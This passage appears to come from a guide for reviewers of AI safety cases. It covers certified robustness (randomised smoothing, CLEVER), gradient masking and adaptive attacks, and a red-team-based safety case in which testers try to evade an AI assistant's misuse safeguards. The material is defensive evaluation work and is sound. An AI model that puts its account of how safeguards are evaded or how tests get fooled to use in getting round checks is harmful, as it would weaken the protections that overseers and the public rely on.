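Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier f into a new one. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method, and Cohen and colleagues improved it.

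The proof rests on how much the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap. Let p be the share of noisy copies that f puts in the most common category. If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the noisy copies still come mostly from the same region, so p cannot fall suddenly. A change of Euclidean size r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The category keeps its majority as long as p stays above one half, where Φ⁻¹ is zero. No change can therefore alter the answer if

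r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, and the certificate covers every change of Euclidean size below 0.32. Since the developer estimates p from a sample, the certificate holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. The calculation uses no gradients, so masking in f can't inflate the certificate.

The certified radius may still be far too small to support the claim. Under the filter's budget, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, a Euclidean distance of 1.74. If all values change equally, a radius of 0.32 guarantees protection only up to about 1.5/255 per value.

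Taking more samples doesn't solve this. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. To reach a radius of 1.74, the developer would need a σ of about 0.46, or more than 115 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. Noise of that size would make many small pictures unrecognisable and lower the filter's ordinary accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues note that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test pictures.

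Certification also takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 pictures with 100,000 copies each require 100 million classifications. The website then has to use the smoothed classifier for real uploads, with many copies of every picture, because the certificate doesn't apply to f on its own.

Vassilev and colleagues describe a later version that combines a pretrained diffusion model with an ordinary classifier. This combination resembles DiffPure, but a defence that purifies each picture once and returns the result has no such certificate, because the proof depends on the vote over many noisy copies.

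Formal verification proves properties of the network itself by following its calculations for every permitted input. It suits small networks best. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) mention in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that checking one input exactly can take a few hours even for a network with a few hundred neurons. Vassilev and colleagues add that the available tools support only some mathematical operations. They also say that in fields such as avionics, formal methods are so expensive that developers use them mainly where regulations require it.

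A reviewer who receives a certificate should check that it covers the deployed system, the same kind of change and the full budget. If the filter had a valid certificate at 8/255 for 40% of the test pictures, the reviewer could rely on 40%, and the true figure would lie between 40% and 62%.

### CLEVER, an estimate presented as a lower bound

CLEVER is a robustness score that appeared in 2018 and seemed to offer something close to a certificate for large networks. It starts from a sound theorem. Let g be a picture's margin over another category, and let L be the steepest slope of the margin anywhere within a distance R. Then no change smaller than

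min(g / L, R)

can move the picture into that category. In the two-input classifier with m = 10x₁ + 10x₂, the margin at (0.1, 0.1) is 2. It falls by 20 for each unit by which both values fall together, so the theorem gives 2/20, or 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network, so CLEVER takes gradients at many random points near the picture and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the largest. Goodfellow's staircase makes every sampled gradient zero, so the estimate of L is also zero and the score rises to R, its maximum, however close the nearest adversarial example is.

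Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a very steep ramp, to answer the possible objection that the theorem doesn't apply to infinitely steep jumps. The theorem does apply to the ramps, and the true L is enormous. But if the ramps take up one millionth of each step, 1,000 random samples of a single input value will all miss them 99.9% of the time, and the estimate of L will still be zero. Goodfellow concluded that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

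Weng and colleagues replied that three features of CLEVER deal with masking. It uses the raw scores, so very confident predictions don't make the gradient vanish. It samples random points around the picture, and these points probably lie outside any small irregularity in the loss. They added BPDA to handle rounding and similar steps. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 ImageNet pictures, skipping any that the network misclassified. The table gives the average score for the second most likely category.

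| Preprocessing | CLEVER score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Colours reduced from 8 bits to 3 | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

The preprocessing no longer raised the score, and all three values were below 0.206, the average size of the changes that a strong attack needed. Weng and colleagues concluded that Goodfellow's concerns "can be safely eliminated".

BPDA helps an evaluator who knows which step masks the gradients, but the front end that Boytsov and colleagues trained is fully differentiable, so an evaluator might see no reason to use BPDA on it. Even with good gradients, random sampling can miss a narrow region where the margin falls steeply. Weng and colleagues intended the CLEVER score for designers who know how their own network works, and it can be useful to them. A safety case reviewer should treat the score as another fallible measurement, not as a lower bound.

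### What published guidance asks for

The NIST taxonomy covers both gradient masking and adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe how BPDA defeated several defences that relied on masking, and say that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. They concede that this is difficult and slow, which makes many evaluations less rigorous. The document is voluntary, sets no pass mark, and lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

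The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* concern safeguards against the misuse of advanced AI systems. They recommend that developers do five things:

- state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom;
- describe the safeguards they plan to use;
- gather evidence that these work, with third parties either producing or assessing it;
- plan regular reassessment;
- decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

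The institute's summary of the principles mentions neither masking nor adaptive attacks. It lists red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards, alongside tests on existing datasets. A developer could follow all five steps using an attack that fails because of masking, unless the reviewer uses the last step to ask about the third premise.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a complete argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. Its safeguards should stop novices from using it to cause large-scale harm. A red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time this takes. A formula then converts the time into risk:

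p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards. The safeguards don't change the chance of success after r answered requests, but they delay those answers by E(r). Suppose a novice needs 50 answers and asks for five a day. Without safeguards this takes 10 days. If the red team needs 60 days to evade the safeguards, the total is 70 days, and most novices may give up. If a better method takes only two days, the total is 12 days. A weak red team therefore makes the risk look too low, just as a weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high.

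In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, one claim serves the same purpose as the third premise. Red team members must be more competent on average than real novices, with comparable resources and good incentives. The evidence for this is the testers' credentials, large payments for success and a ban on holding shares in the company. The testers can submit any input, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would. These conditions encourage adaptive attacks, although Clymer and colleagues don't mention gradient masking in their argument.

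Credentials and payments are indirect evidence, however, and don't measure how often the red team misses a weakness. The developer could measure this by planting several known weaknesses in a copy of the assistant and counting how many the red team finds. The binarization test applies the same idea to image classifiers.

Clymer and colleagues allow for the safeguards failing after release. The red team keeps searching, and the developer must fix any problem within one month. Using example figures, they simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards and found that the risk took about three months to pass the acceptable limit. The plan works only if someone notices the failure, and they acknowledge that it suits slow harms better than quick ones. On the upload website, for example, a single altered picture does its harm as soon as it appears.

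GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It recommends standard reporting of robustness, so that reviewers can compare companies.

Formal standards and laws still leave reviewers to judge whether a developer's attack was strong enough. The second part of ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, covers formal methods, which don't depend on an attack. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and it lists adversarial examples among the threats to address, but it doesn't prescribe a particular attack.

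### What the reviewer should require

The reviewer can ask for separate evidence for each premise. One premise in the table, that the tested filter is the one the website will use, is missing from the developer's argument.

| Premise | Evidence to require | Findings that should block acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Testers ran strong attacks | an attack designed for this defence, its code, and a record of everything the testers tried | the only attack is the one used in training, or accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped |
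| The attacks failed | results for each picture under every attack, with a check on the budget | accuracy over all attacks combined is below the required level |
| They would have succeeded on a vulnerable filter | success on the undefended classifier, and a binarization score with its random control | an attack fails with no limit on the change, or a black-box attack beats the white-box ones and nobody can explain why |
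| The tested filter is the deployed one | identical weights, preprocessing and settings, or differences that only make the tested version weaker | an untested component, or a change since the test |

The last row follows Clymer and colleagues, who require the tested safeguards to be a "conservative proxy" for the deployed ones. The tested safeguards may differ from the deployed ones only in ways that make them easier to defeat.

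The record of attempts helps the reviewer estimate q. An auditor who tried three attacks, studied why each failed and designed a fourth has done more to support the third premise than one who ran a standard package once. The record should include failed attempts, because a list of successful ones alone doesn't show how thorough the search was.

After a blocking finding, the review can continue if the developer repairs the attack and reports the new result, or lowers the claim. If a corrected attack reduces the filter's score from 62% to 45%, the website may still want to use the filter, but the safety case can no longer claim 62%.

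The developer can also make the safety case depend less on the filter. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most defences have no proof behind them and that organisations may need measures beyond adversarial testing. For example, the website could have people check pictures from new accounts before publishing them. The reviewer would then need evidence about the checkers, and a masked weakness in the filter would do less damage.

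### Changes that should trigger retesting

The results apply to one version of the filter under one threat model. The developer should have it tested again after any of these changes:

- new weights, even from retraining with identical settings;
- new preprocessing, or a change in how the system scales or rounds its scores;
- quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits;
- more information for attackers, for instance if the website starts to show scores or someone leaks the weights;
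- a new attack that breaks a similar defence, even if the filter itself hasn't changed.

Quantisation is easy to overlook because developers use it to cut running costs. It replaces a model's usual 32-bit numbers with 8-bit or 4-bit ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that the lower precision amplifies errors and makes models less robust. Rounding the network's internal signals into steps can also flatten the gradients. If the developer only reran PGD on the quantised filter, measured robust accuracy could rise while true robust accuracy fell.

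The tester can begin with the altered pictures saved from the previous test. If some of them fool the new version, they lower its upper bound at once. If none do, the tester has learned little, because the attack computed them for the old version. The tester then still needs to run a new adaptive attack.

### Do these demands cost too much?

Developers can object that these tests require rare skills and a lot of computing power, and that they delay useful products. Clymer and colleagues partly share this concern, warning that evaluations built on overly cautious assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

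The earlier example gives a rough idea of when a stronger test is worth its cost. Of the 100 defences, 59 survive the weak attack, and 40 of those aren't robust. A stronger test of all 59 would catch 36 of the 40. If each test costs C and each mistaken acceptance costs W, the testing is worthwhile when 36W is greater than 59C, or when a mistake costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a test. A mistake almost certainly costs that much for a filter that keeps seriously harmful pictures off a large website, but it may not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

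Developers also control much of the work involved in testing. An unusual defence with random preprocessing and a long purification loop needs an attack designed for it, while a plain adversarially trained network is much easier to test with existing methods. Developers should consider this extra work before choosing the more complicated design. A small company that can't afford an adaptive attack can leave the robustness claim out of its safety case and rely on other protections, such as human checks.

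A reviewer can always ask for one more attack. The reviewer and the developer can limit these requests by agreeing before the tests how much expert time and computing the auditor will spend, and which results will count as a pass. The safety case should then state the claim in those terms, for example that the filter kept 62% accuracy against an auditor with full access who spent four weeks on adaptive attacks. If the possible harm is too serious for such a claim, the developer needs a certificate or a safeguard that still works when the filter fails.
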